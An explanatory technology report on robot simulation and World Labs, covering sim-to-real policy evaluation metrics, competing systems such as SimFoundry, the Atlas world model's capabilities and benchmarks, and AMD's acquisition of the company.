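The replay in step 3 is "open loop", meaning the robot doesn't react to what happens. If the simulated cable slips and the real one doesn't, the simulation is at fault, because there was no policy to respond differently. But a working policy does react, and a slightly wrong image can lead it to move differently, so the team also has to compare the simulation with the real robot while a policy is in control.

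The variations help with quantities that nobody can measure exactly, such as friction. Suppose a gripper holds a 100-gram marker between two fingers. The marker weighs about 0.98 newtons, and the most that friction can hold up is

$$F_{\max} = 2\mu N$$

where $N$ is the force from each finger and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. If $\mu$ is 0.3 and each finger presses with 2 newtons, friction can hold 1.2 newtons and the marker stays put. If $\mu$ is really 0.2, friction can hold only 0.8 newtons and the marker falls. A policy trained only at 0.3 might learn to press with 2 newtons. One trained on values from 0.2 to 0.4 has to press with about 2.5 to succeed every time, so it should also work with the real marker.

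### When a simulator ranks policies correctly

Training produces many saved versions of a policy, called checkpoints, which developers have to test to find the best one. Testing on a real robot is slow because a person has to reset the objects after each attempt. Simulated tests would take much less time and work, but developers have not widely adopted them as a reliable substitute, according to *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

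World Labs argues that a simulation doesn't have to match real success rates as long as it leads to the same decisions. This made-up example has three policies and two simulators:

| Policy | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| B | 70% | 45% | 82% |
| C | 40% | 15% | 45% |

Simulator 1 scores every policy 25 to 30 points too low but correctly ranks A first. Simulator 2's scores are off by at most 12 points, but they put B first, even though B fails three times as often as A.

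Researchers usually measure the agreement with the Pearson correlation coefficient. If $s_i$ is a policy's success rate in simulation, $t_i$ is its real one, and a bar marks the average, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(t_i-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

A perfect straight-line relationship gives a correlation of 1. The correlation is 0.997 for Simulator 1 and 0.90 for Simulator 2, so someone using a simulator with a correlation of 0.9 can still choose the wrong policy.

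Many papers therefore add a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation. Each policy's violation is the largest gap in real performance between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, or 0 if there is none. The measure is the average of these violations. Simulator 1 scores 0. Simulator 2 swaps A and B, whose real scores differ by 0.2, so it scores (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or about 0.13.

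A correct ranking still doesn't tell a factory whether the best policy is good enough. For that it needs the real success rate.

### SceniX's earlier test

SceniX's founders had tested the idea before the purchase. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) scanned a robot's workspace with an iPhone and stored its appearance as splats. They modelled an object as points joined by springs, then filmed a person handling it. Software adjusted the springs until the simulated object moved like the one in the video.

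They trained four types of policy on real demonstrations only, and tested various checkpoints both in the simulation and on a real arm. These are the correlations:

| | Packing a plush toy | Threading a rope through a clip | Pushing a T-shaped block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Without colour correction | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Without tuned physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
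| Nvidia's Isaac Lab | – | 0.237 | 0.649 |

The colour correction was needed because an iPhone and the robot's cameras record slightly different colours. For the block, wrong colours hurt the results far more than wrong friction did. Appearance can therefore matter as much as physics, at least for policies that rely on cameras.

In Isaac Lab, Zhang and colleagues had to model the rope as a jointed chain and could not get a plush toy to behave stably. They set up this rival simulation themselves, so someone with more experience of Isaac Lab might have done better. The rank violation for the rope was 0.174, worse than Simulator 2's, though some of that may be noise because they tested each checkpoint only 16 to 27 times per task.

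### The results of 28 July

The July results were bigger and more varied, though World Labs gave fewer numbers. It published them seven days after the purchase, so SceniX must have done most of the work on its own.

| Robot | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| RB-Y1 | Routing a power cord around a refrigerator with two arms | One hour without intervention |
| YAM | Sliding, routing, plugging in and unplugging cables | One hour without intervention |
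| Flexiv | Moving test tubes | One hour without intervention |
| xArm | Picking markers out of clutter one at a time | One hour without intervention |
| xArm | Picking pencils out of clutter one at a time | One hour without intervention |
| ALOHA | Packing a box with two arms | Completed, also under changed lighting |

World Labs says it trained these policies with "zero real-world training data". This refers only to policy training, and the team does record real demonstrations when it builds the simulation.

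Cables are hard to simulate, and five robot models from different makers is a wide range. But World Labs did not give a success rate or the number of attempts for any of these tasks. If the Flexiv robot moved a test tube every 30 seconds, it made 120 attempts in its hour. Even with no failures, its true failure rate could be as high as 2.5% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about one failure every 20 minutes. World Labs also didn't say how many one-hour runs it had tried. It wrote of robots working reliably "for hours", but each run it reported lasted one hour.

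For the ranking test, World Labs used a different task, in which an ALOHA robot picks up a cube, passes it from one arm to the other and puts it down. The company compared several policy designs and checkpoints. It tested each checkpoint 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on the real robot, half with the cube in positions like those used in training and half with it elsewhere.

According to World Labs, the policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real robot, showed matching improvement during training, and failed in similar areas of the table. In one pair of videos, the policy grips the cube too close to its edge and nearly drops it in both simulation and reality. The company illustrated the comparison with charts, but its text does not give a correlation coefficient, success rates or the number of checkpoints.

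The number of trials limits how fine a ranking the test could confirm. The standard error of a success rate $p$ measured over $n$ trials is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a policy that succeeds 80% of the time, that is 0.9 points in simulation and 4 points on the real robot. The simulation could distinguish two checkpoints three points apart, but 100 real trials of each would be too few to check whether it had ranked such close checkpoints correctly.

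A cube is also about the easiest object to simulate, because it is rigid and has flat sides. World Labs did not publish a ranking test for any of the cable tasks, where a simulator is more likely to be inaccurate. The company ran all the tests itself, and no outside group has reported repeating them.

### Was it the first?

World Labs said that "for the first time" policies trained entirely in simulation had transferred across varied robots and tasks, while simulated tests had predicted how policies would rank on real hardware.

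Each half of this had been done before. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) found a strong correlation between simulated and real tests. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues reported both halves together in *SimFoundry* (2026), the month before World Labs' announcement, and credited three earlier systems with the same combination, including RE3SIM and GSWorld from 2025. Most of the SimFoundry team worked at Nvidia or Stanford, and Fei-Fei Li was a co-author.

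World Labs could defend a narrower claim, because it used five robot models and several kinds of cable, while SimFoundry used two robot set-ups and no soft objects. But half of World Labs' evidence, the part about ranking, comes from one robot and one rigid cube.

### SimFoundry

SimFoundry builds its simulation automatically from one video. It picks a representative frame, estimates the distance to everything in it, and finds the objects. It then cuts them out one at a time, filling in the picture behind each before looking for the next. A generative model turns each cut-out into a mesh, and other software positions the mesh and adds joints to things like drawers. A vision-language model supplies a mass and a friction value. Finally, a physics engine separates any objects that overlap and lets the scene settle.

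The system can also make "digital cousins", variations that keep what matters for the task, and propose new tasks with the same objects. In a digital cousin, a mug might have a different handle or sit on top of a plate instead of beside it.

Ranawaka and colleagues tested five types of policy on seven tasks. The average correlation between simulated and real success was 0.911, with a rank violation of only 0.018. When they scored the separate steps of each task, the correlation rose to 0.95. The correlation for PolaRiS, an earlier system, was more than 0.59 lower on the same policies. This comparison is slightly unfair to PolaRiS, which works better when developers first train the policies briefly in its simulation. Ranawaka and colleagues skipped that training for both systems.

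Policies trained only on SimFoundry's data put a pot on a stove in 99% of real-world attempts and stacked dishes in 100%. They did worse outside the original scene. When the task was to put away a marker, a policy trained on an exact copy of the scene never succeeded in new layouts, and adding varied layouts to the training data raised the success rate only to 16%. In a test with many tasks, training on simulated data raised real-world success from 28% to about 45% on tasks the data covered, but from 26% to at most 29% on other tasks.

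These numbers make SimFoundry the better-documented system. World Labs' system may be more capable, given the cables, but its announcement doesn't include the figures needed to show that.

### Training in generated rooms

SimFoundry and SceniX both start from a real place, whereas *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written instruction. The researchers, at the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, used GPT-4o to turn an instruction such as "put the pen in the pen holder" into a layout, and a system called EmbodiedGen to generate the room and objects. This is closer to how most people use Marble, except that the robot can pick up the objects.

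The researchers made 100 scenes and started with a policy that had been trained on real recordings and succeeded in 9.7% of simulated attempts. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only when it completed the task. After five days on eight graphics cards, its success rate was 79.8%.

The researchers ran the old and new policies 120 times each on a real robot arm, across 12 arrangements of objects. Success rose from 21.7% to 75%. The share of attempts with a bad grip, a dropped object or a similar slip fell from 66.7% to 18.3%. The new policy moved a screwdriver in 5 of 10 attempts, although the generated scenes had not included one, and the old policy never moved it.

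Choi and colleagues also varied the number of training scenes, with these results in simulation:

| Training scenes | Success in those scenes | Success in 50 unseen scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% |
| 3 | 88.7% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.4% |
| 25 | 84.3% | 77.6% |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% |

A policy trained on one scene largely learns that scene. For comparison, a policy trained on three hand-designed scenes succeeded 96.7% of the time in those scenes and 36.5% of the time in the unseen generated ones.

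This is good evidence that training in varied, generated simulations helps real robots. It is less encouraging for World Labs' business, because most of the benefit came from the first 25 scenes, and 25 Marble worlds would bring in only about $32. The benefit may have leveled off partly because the computing budget stayed the same however many scenes the policy had to learn. Working objects are harder to supply than scenes. Choi and colleagues tested only picking things up and putting them down, mainly because EmbodiedGen couldn't reliably generate objects for much else.

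### Learning the physics from recordings

In the interview, Yunzhu Li said a simulator for robots doesn't have to rely only on physics or only on data. He objected to video models because an object in their output may vanish when the robot pushes it, which teaches the robot nothing useful.

His group at Columbia has tried learned simulators of both kinds. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) presented one that predicts video. In November 2026 the group and its collaborators followed it with 3D World Simulator, which predicts in three dimensions (*Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, 2026). Depth cameras record the scene as coloured points, which a network compresses into a coarse 3D grid, $z_t$. A second network predicts the next grid from the current one, a few earlier ones and the robot's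 action. A decoder turns the predicted grid into splats and readings for touch sensors on the robot's fingertips.

Small errors could add up, as they do in generated video. The researchers therefore have the model predict $K$ steps ahead from its own output during training, and penalise the error at each step:

$$L = \frac{e_1 + \gamma e_2 + \gamma^2 e_3 + \dots + \gamma^{K-1} e_K}{K}$$

Here $e_1$ is the squared difference between the predicted and real grids at the first step, $e_2$ is the squared difference at the second, and so on. The factor $\gamma$ sets how much later steps count. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, an error at the third step counts 0.81 times as much as one at the first. The team starts with a small $K$ and raises it as the model improves.

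It tested the model on six two-armed tasks, including folding cloth and threading rope. Over 200 steps, the model's average error in the shape of objects was 11.52, compared with 15.97 for the best of six rival models and 16.64 for a version of Nvidia's Cosmos. The model also had the lowest error for touch. Policies trained only on its output did about as well on the real robot as policies trained on real recordings.

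The model runs at 50 steps a second, and nobody has to choose a friction coefficient. But it needs about two hours of robot recordings for each task, so it saves less human work than one might expect from training in simulation. The researchers also trained a version on 198 everyday objects and used it to plan movements for objects it hadn't seen. If that works more widely, new tasks might need much less recording.

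### Friction, soft objects and labour

A video doesn't show how slippery a marker is, and SimFoundry's friction values are a model's guess from a picture. Varying the friction makes a trained policy more robust, but it doesn't make a ranking of policies correct. Suppose one policy grips the 100-gram marker with 2 newtons of force and another with 3. At a friction coefficient of 0.3, both hold the marker and score the same in the simulator. At 0.2, only the second does, so ranking them correctly requires a coefficient close to the real one.

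Soft objects are harder to simulate than rigid ones. A rigid block only moves and turns, while a rope can bend anywhere along its length, and its stiffness may vary from one part to another. Zhang and colleagues' simulator, which uses springs to model soft objects, ran at 5 to 30 frames a second on one graphics card.

Rebuilding each task in simulation also takes work. Zhang and colleagues had to scan the workspace and every object, separate the scan into robot, objects and background in an editing program, and film someone handling the objects. SimFoundry automates most of this with about five minutes of processing per object, so a table with 12 objects takes about an hour. Another three minutes of manual adjustment per object makes the copy noticeably more accurate. But SimFoundry handles only tabletop scenes.

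World Labs hasn't said how long its process takes. It combines different modelling techniques depending on the task, which suggests that engineers still make many of the choices. Yunzhu Li said reconstruction was still expensive, and that World Labs' skill at rebuilding a scene from a few pictures was a reason to join. In September World Labs listed this kind of work as a use of Atlas, but its blog index, *Research & Insights*, shows no further posts devoted to robots between the July results and 12 November.

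## Atlas, September to November 2026

Until September, World Labs had one model that built Marble's stored scenes and another, RTFM, that generated frames. Atlas, which the company announced on 1 September 2026, does both. World Labs trained it from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data, and plans to use it in future versions of Marble. Only selected partners could use Atlas until 12 November, when the company opened it to everyone.

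### One sequence, with a position for every image

World Labs describes Atlas as a multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer. The model takes in a sequence of items, which can be text, images, camera poses or depth maps (images in which each pixel records a distance), and treats a video as a series of images. It generates the next item by removing noise, adds it to the sequence, then repeats the process.

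Every image and depth map comes with a camera pose, as in RTFM. If $x_i$ is an image and $c_i$ is its pose, Atlas draws the next image from the distribution

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, c_1, \dots, x_n, c_n, c_{n+1})$$

where $c_{n+1}$ is the pose the user has asked for. World Labs calls the images and their poses a spatial context.

One network can do many jobs this way, because each job is only a different kind of sequence:

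| Job | What goes in | What Atlas adds |
|---|---|---|
| Video along a camera path | One or more images and a list of poses | An image for each pose |
| Reconstruction | Photographs and their poses | A depth map for each photograph |
| A 3D scene from one picture | The picture | New views and their depth maps, which become splats |
| A robot's view of a real place | Frames from a phone video and the path of the robot's camera | Colour and depth images along the path |
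| Image generation | Text | A picture or a panorama |

Users can make up the poses. For example, a user can place a picture of a library ten metres from one of a greenhouse and have Atlas generate a passage between them. Justin Johnson said in a Hacker News discussion that johnsutor (2026) started on launch day that World Labs had made its one-minute demonstration video this way, from seven unrelated images.

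### From three photographs to an aerial view

World Labs' example of reconstruction is a property with a garden, a cottage and a main house. Suppose someone has a ground-level photograph of each and wants to see the whole place from the air. The process goes roughly like this:

1. Software works out the camera pose of each photograph. According to Johnson, the photographs need to overlap for this, so that some part of the property appears in more than one.
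2. Atlas compresses the photographs into smaller grids of numbers and puts them into its context with their poses.
3. The user draws a camera path from the lawn to a point above the roofs, which gives a list of new poses.
4. Atlas starts from noise at the first new pose and removes the noise in steps. Attention lets each part of the new image draw on the photographs that show the same thing.
5. The finished image joins the context, and Atlas goes on to the next pose.
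6. If the user wants a 3D scene, Atlas also generates depth maps and combines them into a point cloud. It then fills the gaps and turns the cloud into splats.

The sixth step relies on simple geometry. Suppose the corner of a window is at depth $d$ and appears $u$ pixels to the right of the picture's centre. If the camera's focal length is $f$ pixels, the corner's distance to the right is

$$X = \frac{u\,d}{f}$$

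With a depth of 4 metres, an offset of 300 pixels and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the corner is 1.2 metres to the side of the camera's axis. The height works the same way, and the camera pose then gives the corner's location on the property. A second photograph of the corner should lead to the same point. If one of the depths is off by 10 centimetres, the reconstructed wall may have a bump or a double edge.

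When Atlas has only the photograph of the garden, it has to make up the cottage's appearance, and the roof could be slate, tile or thatch. A photograph of the cottage shows that the roof is tiled, and a photograph of the main house shows what that house looks like.

Atlas still has to guess at some of an aerial view, because photographs from the ground show little of the top of a roof. Tiles are easy to continue from the visible edge, but Atlas could leave out a skylight in the middle and the roof would still look right. The same applies to World Labs' second example, in which the company used two to 25 ground-level pictures of Stanford's Main Quad to generate flights high above the campus.

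Johnson said Atlas can be limited to predicting depth for the pixels in the input photographs, which leaves holes where no camera saw anything. Surveyors and others who can't accept invented parts of a scene can use it this way.

### What Atlas can't do

Atlas generates up to one minute of video at 1440p, and its context can hold more than a hundred input images. World Labs says two or three are typically enough for a faithful reconstruction. The project's lead, who posts on Hacker News as keunhong, said the length of the context limits Atlas much as it limits language models. Choosing which images to put in the context for each view, as RTFM did, would in principle let Atlas cover a much larger area.

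Atlas is weaker at motion. One commenter noticed that in the reframed videos time seemed to stop whenever the camera moved. Some of these clips show a "bullet time" effect. World Labs' staff filmed an event with three to five phones or action cameras, then had Atlas generate footage from a camera moving around the frozen moment. Johnson replied that Atlas can handle some movement, such as cars in a street and waves on water, and that the company planned to improve it.

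Other commenters found flaws in the examples World Labs had chosen to show. One saw dominoes appear and vanish in a clip of them falling. Another explored the scenes on the company's site and thought a drum set and a vending machine were flat, with no back. These are single remarks about a few scenes.

Two questions in the discussion went unanswered. One person wanted to hang paintings of known sizes on 8-by-5-foot walls and asked whether Atlas would preserve those measurements. The developer of a computer-aided design app asked whether it could output surfaces that users can edit by typing in a dimension. His users have the same problem as the architect with the 900-millimetre door, and splats and point clouds don't solve it.

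### The camera-control test

World Labs published two evaluations. In the first, it gave Atlas and five video models one image and a camera path of one to three movements, and outside raters judged which video followed the path better. They preferred Atlas to MiniMax H3 75% of the time, to Gemini Omni Flash 81%, to Happy Horse 1.1 86%, to FLUX 3 93% and to Seedance 2.5 94%.

Atlas received the path as exact camera poses. The other models don't accept poses, so World Labs described the path in words, using film terms such as "truck" (slide sideways) and "crane" (move up or down). If the path slides 1.5 metres to the right and rises 2 metres, the description "truck right, then crane up" leaves both distances unspecified. Atlas's lead grew as the paths became more complex, which you would expect when the words have to convey more.

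World Labs acknowledged that better prompts might have helped some of the rivals. The test is still useful to film-makers, because Atlas gives them a kind of control that these products lack. But it is weak evidence that Atlas handles 3D space better than the rivals do. World Labs could have tested that better by comparing Atlas with rivals that accept camera positions as numbers, such as Nvidia's Cosmos 3 or the view generator in Tencent's HY-World 2.0.

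The raters also judged only camera movement, so a video could win even if it looked worse. World Labs did not say how many raters or videos there were.

### The reconstruction test

The second evaluation has a right answer. Each model got a few images of a scene with their camera poses, and had to predict the 3D position of whatever each pixel showed. World Labs scored the models by mean absolute relative error. In its usual form, if $p_i$ is the true position of a point, measured from the camera, and $\hat p_i$ is the predicted one, this is

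$$\text{AbsRel} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\|\hat p_i - p_i\|}{\|p_i\|}$$

An error of 0.01 means a point is typically off by 1% of its distance. Atlas averaged 0.0253 over seven datasets, and the best of five specialised open-source models averaged 0.0287. For a wall 4 metres away, those errors are about 10 and 11.5 centimetres.

The table gives the errors in thousandths. The last column shows whichever of the five did best on that dataset.

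| Dataset | Atlas | Runner-up overall | Best rival on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTU | 8.6 | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| ETH3D | 9.3 | 18.7 | 11.4 |
| KITTI | 60.0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| NRGBD | 6.5 | 13.3 | 10.5 |
| 7-Scenes | 37.8 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| Tanks and Temples | 42.4 | 42.4 | 40.2 |
| ScanNet | 12.4 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Average | 25.3 | 28.7 | 26.7 |

Atlas did worse than one rival on Tanks and Temples and nearly tied with another on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes filmed from a car. More than two thirds of its lead over the runner-up comes from ETH3D and NRGBD. But it would still lead, 25.3 to 26.7, if it were compared with the best of the five rivals on each dataset. That is impressive for a model that also generates video, since the rivals do little besides reconstruction.

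The errors are too large for some of the uses World Labs has in mind. On KITTI, a 6% error is 1.2 metres for a car 20 metres away. Indoors, an error of 10 centimetres at 4 metres is fine for a film set, but it could make a robot misjudge whether it fits through a gap.

### How fair was the comparison?

One of the five rivals was VGGT-Ω, from Oxford and Meta, which turns a set of photographs into depth maps and camera poses in a single pass through a network (Wang, Chen et al., 2026). It takes only the photographs as input, but World Labs' test also supplied the poses, which Atlas can use directly. World Labs says it reran every rival under a common protocol, but it didn't explain how it handled this difference.

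It also didn't say how far apart the cameras were, which can make a large difference. *When Wider Views Fail* (2026) tested three reconstruction models on two scenes with a building in the middle, first using photographs from a narrow range of angles and then from wider ranges. It measured the results with an F-score, which is high only if most predicted points lie close to a reference model and most of the reference model has predicted points near it.

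On the first scene, Pi3X, another of Atlas's rivals, scored 86% when the photographs spanned 30 degrees, 14% when they spanned 135 degrees and 15% when they spanned a full circle. VGGT-Ω stayed between 81% and 89% throughout. A test with closely spaced photographs could therefore make two models look similar even if one would fail on the house and garden. The study did not include Atlas, and its reference was a proxy for the true geometry.

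VGGT-Ω's scores have a separate problem. On 8 September, a week after World Labs announced Atlas, VGGT-Ω's developers released a retrained version to address "a potential concern with the original checkpoint". On the download page, Facebook Research's *vggt-omega* (2026), they still recommend the original for everyday pictures, but they mark it "no benchmarking" and ask people to use the new version for future comparisons.

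A common reason for such a warning is contamination, meaning that test scenes got into the training data. On that page the developers confirm the warning but don't use the word "contamination", so the cause is unconfirmed. World Labs published its results before the new version came out, so it must have tested an original version. If that model had trained on test scenes, its scores would be too good, and Atlas's true lead over it would be larger than reported.

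VGGT-Ω's developers published lists of the training sequences they took from eight datasets, so anyone can compare them with the tests. Nobody outside World Labs can do the same for Atlas, because the company has described its training data only as a large and diverse collection.

### What World Labs withheld

World Labs released no paper, model card or code with the announcement, as Radiance Fields' *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas* pointed out. The company also didn't disclose Atlas's parameter count or the amount of computing power used to train it.

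One of World Labs' main claims is hard to assess because the company gave no figures. It says it trained a series of increasingly large models and that each new level of computing power brought new capabilities. Wang and colleagues made a similar claim about VGGT-Ω and published a curve showing that error fell steadily as the model grew from 0.2 billion to 10 billion parameters and the training data from about 2,000 sequences to 2 million. Their curve makes World Labs' claim more believable, at least for reconstruction, but it doesn't show how much Atlas would improve with more computing power.

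It is also impossible to tell whether Atlas beat its rivals because of its design or because World Labs spent more on it. The company had raised $1 billion in February, and some of the rival models came from university groups.

The one hint about the data comes from a World Labs customer, who wrote in the Hacker News discussion that a vendor of 3D models for AI training had named the company as a client. The claim is second-hand, but it is consistent with Li's 2024 statement that World Labs would train on a mix of real and synthetic data.

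### Is Atlas a simulator?

World Labs says Atlas "serves as a world simulator", and it defines a simulator as something that predicts how a world responds to actions. Atlas is best at handling camera movement, which doesn't change the world. A user can ask what a kitchen looks like from the window, but World Labs hasn't described a way to push a cup off the table and see where it lands.

Johnson put the claim more modestly on Hacker News, where he placed Atlas "somewhere between renderer and simulator" because it generates consistent views and can also output explicit 3D that helps people build simulations. He said it isn't a planner, since it doesn't output actions, but its simulations could help train one.

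This is a fair description of what Atlas does with geometry. In its June essay, World Labs also wanted physics from a simulator, and Atlas supplies much less of that. How much this matters depends on the robot's job. A robot that drives through an office changes little besides its own position, so good geometry is most of what it needs. For its demonstration, World Labs filmed two large spaces with a phone, gave Atlas 24 frames of each, and generated what several kinds of robot would see along new routes. For handling objects, World Labs says only that Atlas "aids" in building the simulation, and the physics has to come from methods like SceniX's.

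Using the same model to generate a building and the robot's view of it is risky, even for driving. If Atlas generates a doorway in a wall that no camera filmed, the doorway can appear in both, and developers could find the mistake only by comparing the simulation with the real building.

Johnson also corrected a commenter who thought World Labs was betting on explicit 3D. He said many of the Atlas results were frames generated without a stored 3D scene, and that users can ask for explicit 3D when they need it. This is quite a change of emphasis from the company's March essay, which compared generating a world frame by frame to writing out a sorted list by hand.

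He said camera poses were one of the biggest differences between Atlas and Genie 3, whose users steer with the keyboard. They can't specify an exact viewpoint or use photographs from several positions to shape the world, but they can type in an event and watch the world change.

One commenter asked why World Labs didn't have Atlas also generate a robot's actions by removing noise, as it does images. Johnson said only that Atlas doesn't "currently" predict actions. The design seems to allow it, since an action could be another kind of item in the sequence. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 already takes actions as input and generates them as output.

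### Frameboy

In September, Johnson wouldn't give a figure for Atlas's speed, because it depends on the image size, the number of noise-removal steps, the amount of context and the chips. He thought the ideal would be a rough version for trying out ideas quickly, followed by a slow one for the finished work.

World Labs released the fast version on 5 November. The company's *Frameboy* (2026) describes a demo that streams images from cloud GPUs to a browser at up to 15 frames a second while the user steers the camera. Before that, users set a few camera positions, waited tens of seconds or minutes for the video, and had to wait again whenever they moved a position.

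At 15 frames a second, the model has 67 milliseconds to generate each frame. If it needed 30 noise-removal steps, each pass through the network would have to finish in about 2 milliseconds; with four steps, each pass could take about 17. World Labs says only that Frameboy runs a highly optimised variant of Atlas, but its September announcement named two techniques that would help, distillation and caching. Distillation trains a copy of the model to do the same work in fewer steps. Caching stores the results of processing the input photographs so that the model doesn't have to process them again for every frame.

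For Frameboy scenes that began as a single picture, World Labs had Atlas generate more views of the surroundings in advance and put them into the context. The fast model can then draw on those views, which is easier than inventing a world as the user walks through it. This approach is closer to RTFM than the new name suggests. World Labs says RTFM was mainly for filling in between existing viewpoints, and that Atlas is much larger than RTFM and trained on orders of magnitude more data.

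As with RTFM, World Labs gave no measurements of how consistent Frameboy's scenes stay over a long walk. Frameboy is also still expensive to run. The company admits that it needs a powerful cloud server and "is not cheap compared to local rendering methods", but expects better hardware and software to bring the cost down.

### Viewfinder, Chisel and the November release

Frameboy offered only scenes that World Labs had chosen. Users needed Viewfinder, a web app then in closed beta, to explore their own. A week later, on 12 November, World Labs opened Atlas to everyone, along with Viewfinder, three other tools, a developer API and a Blender integration.

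In Viewfinder, the user starts with a photograph or a generated picture and builds a scene one view at a time. Each new view has colour and depth, so the user can see the 3D space taking shape and decide where to point the virtual camera next. The app accepts up to 64 images of a real place, fewer than the hundred or more that World Labs says the model can use. Users can export single frames, video clips or splats (Foroudian, 2026, *World Labs Atlas for 3D world creation*).

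Chisel had been a part of Marble that designers used to lay out a room from boxes by hand. In the new version, an AI agent does this from instructions in ordinary language. The Chinese technology outlet ifanr reports that the agent can work from pictures, documents, web pages and existing 3D models, and that Atlas then generates the finished images and splats from the plain layout. Of the other two tools, one changes the lighting of a splat scene and the other converts splats into a textured mesh.

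In September, a Hacker News commenter called Atlas "completely useless" for planning game levels because splats have no surfaces to collide with. The mesh tool partly addresses this complaint, but how well depends on the quality of the meshes, and Marble's meshes had holes and stray blobs.

ifanr listed these prices in credits. The dollar figures assume the rate that World Labs' *Credits* gives for the older Marble API, and the price of Atlas credits may differ.

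| Item | Credits | Cost at the older rate |
|---|---|---|
| One frame in Viewfinder | 50 | $0.04 |
| One set of finished images in Chisel | 160 | $0.13 |
| A full splat scene | 5,000 | $4.00 |
| A million output tokens from Chisel's agent | 10,000 | $8.00 |

New users get 10,000 credits free. Someone with three photographs of a house could generate 20 more views and a full splat scene for 6,000 credits, or $4.80 at the older rate. The splat scene alone costs about three times as many credits as a Marble world made from a text prompt, so Marble remains cheaper for anyone who doesn't need to control the viewpoints or match a real place.

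The agent in Chisel runs on Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model that World Labs paid to use. The model decides where the walls go, although Li had written a year earlier that the best multimodal language models were barely better than chance at judging distance and size. Google had made a similar choice with Genie 4, in which Gemini models plan the events.

ifanr tried Chisel with an AI-drawn imitation of a notebook doodle, with a small house, a tree, a smiling sun and a winding path. The system first made a reference picture, and then the agent built a plain 3D model of the scene, adding doors, windows and signs. It also checked for objects that floated in the air or passed through each other, and fixed them. At the end it offered several unobstructed camera positions and a choice of weather, time of day and mood. ifanr also used a single sentence to build a hillside city in the style of Chongqing.

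Martin Casado, whose firm co-led World Labs' 2024 funding, called Atlas the biggest step in 3D generation and reconstruction since generative AI took off. ifanr's test supports the smaller claim that a newcomer can turn a drawing into a usable scene without learning 3D software. The test couldn't show how accurate Atlas is, because a doodle has no true dimensions to check the scene against.

A better test would be to photograph a room, measure it, and compare the measurements with the 3D scene Atlas produces. The free credits would cover it, although World Labs' ban on benchmarking may still apply.

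## AMD buys World Labs, September to November 2026

World Labs signed an agreement on 28 September 2026 to sell itself to AMD, which was already a shareholder and technical partner. This was seven months after the $1 billion round and four weeks after World Labs announced Atlas. AMD announced on 16 November that it had completed the purchase.

### The terms

AMD agreed to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion, all in AMD stock, according to *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute* (Gibson, 2026). The deal needed approval from regulators. AMD expected to complete it by the end of the year and did so in seven weeks.

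Li became AMD's chief scientist and an executive vice president, reporting to Lisa Su. World Labs said that Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall lead its team with her. The company didn't mention the fourth founder, Christoph Lassner, in its statement, so his role after the sale is unclear.

AMD did not disclose World Labs' revenue when it announced the deal. Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li’s physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion*, reported that the companies did not say how many employees World Labs had. The companies also did not say how much of the price depends on employees staying, or whether the agreement set a number of shares or a dollar value.

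That last detail could be worth more than a billion dollars to the sellers, because AMD's share price moved a lot that autumn. The shares closed at $504.80 on 30 October, down 10.88% in a day, and at $466.84 on the next trading day, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). The close on 29 October must therefore have been about $566.

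If the companies had signed that day, with AMD at $566 a share, $8.2 billion would have equaled 14.5 million shares. If the agreement fixed that number, the sellers' shares would have been worth $6.8 billion two trading days later. If it fixed the dollar value, AMD would have had to issue 17.6 million shares instead, at its existing shareholders' expense. Some agreements split the risk by fixing the number of shares only while the price stays within a certain range.

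A week after completing its purchase of World Labs, AMD registered up to 336.9 million shares for sale, most of them linked to warrants (rights to buy shares later) and acquisitions, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Shares Extend Losses After Resale Filing* (2026). At early November's share prices, the World Labs purchase would account for only about 5% of that total, so most of the filing must concern other deals.

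### Why AMD wanted a model laboratory

Su explained that to build chips for AI models, AMD has to understand how the models are changing. World Labs' researchers continue their own work on models and also work with AMD's engineers, so that what they learn can influence future hardware and software.

Memory is a good example of how this might help. A model like Atlas keeps saved keys and values for every image in its context. In a standard transformer, they take up

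$$M = 2\,L\,n\,d\,b$$

bytes, where $L$ is the number of layers, $n$ is the number of tokens, $d$ is the length of each key and value, and $b$ is the number of bytes per number. World Labs hasn't published these figures for Atlas. But a model with 40 layers, keys of 4,096 numbers and 2 bytes per number would need about 262 gigabytes for 100 images of 4,000 tokens each. That fits in the 432 gigabytes of AMD's MI455X, though not in the 80 gigabytes of the H100 that ran RTFM's demo.

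Researchers have ways to shrink this store, and how much memory a chip needs depends partly on whether those methods work well enough for world models. Designing a chip takes years, so AMD benefits from learning of such results early.

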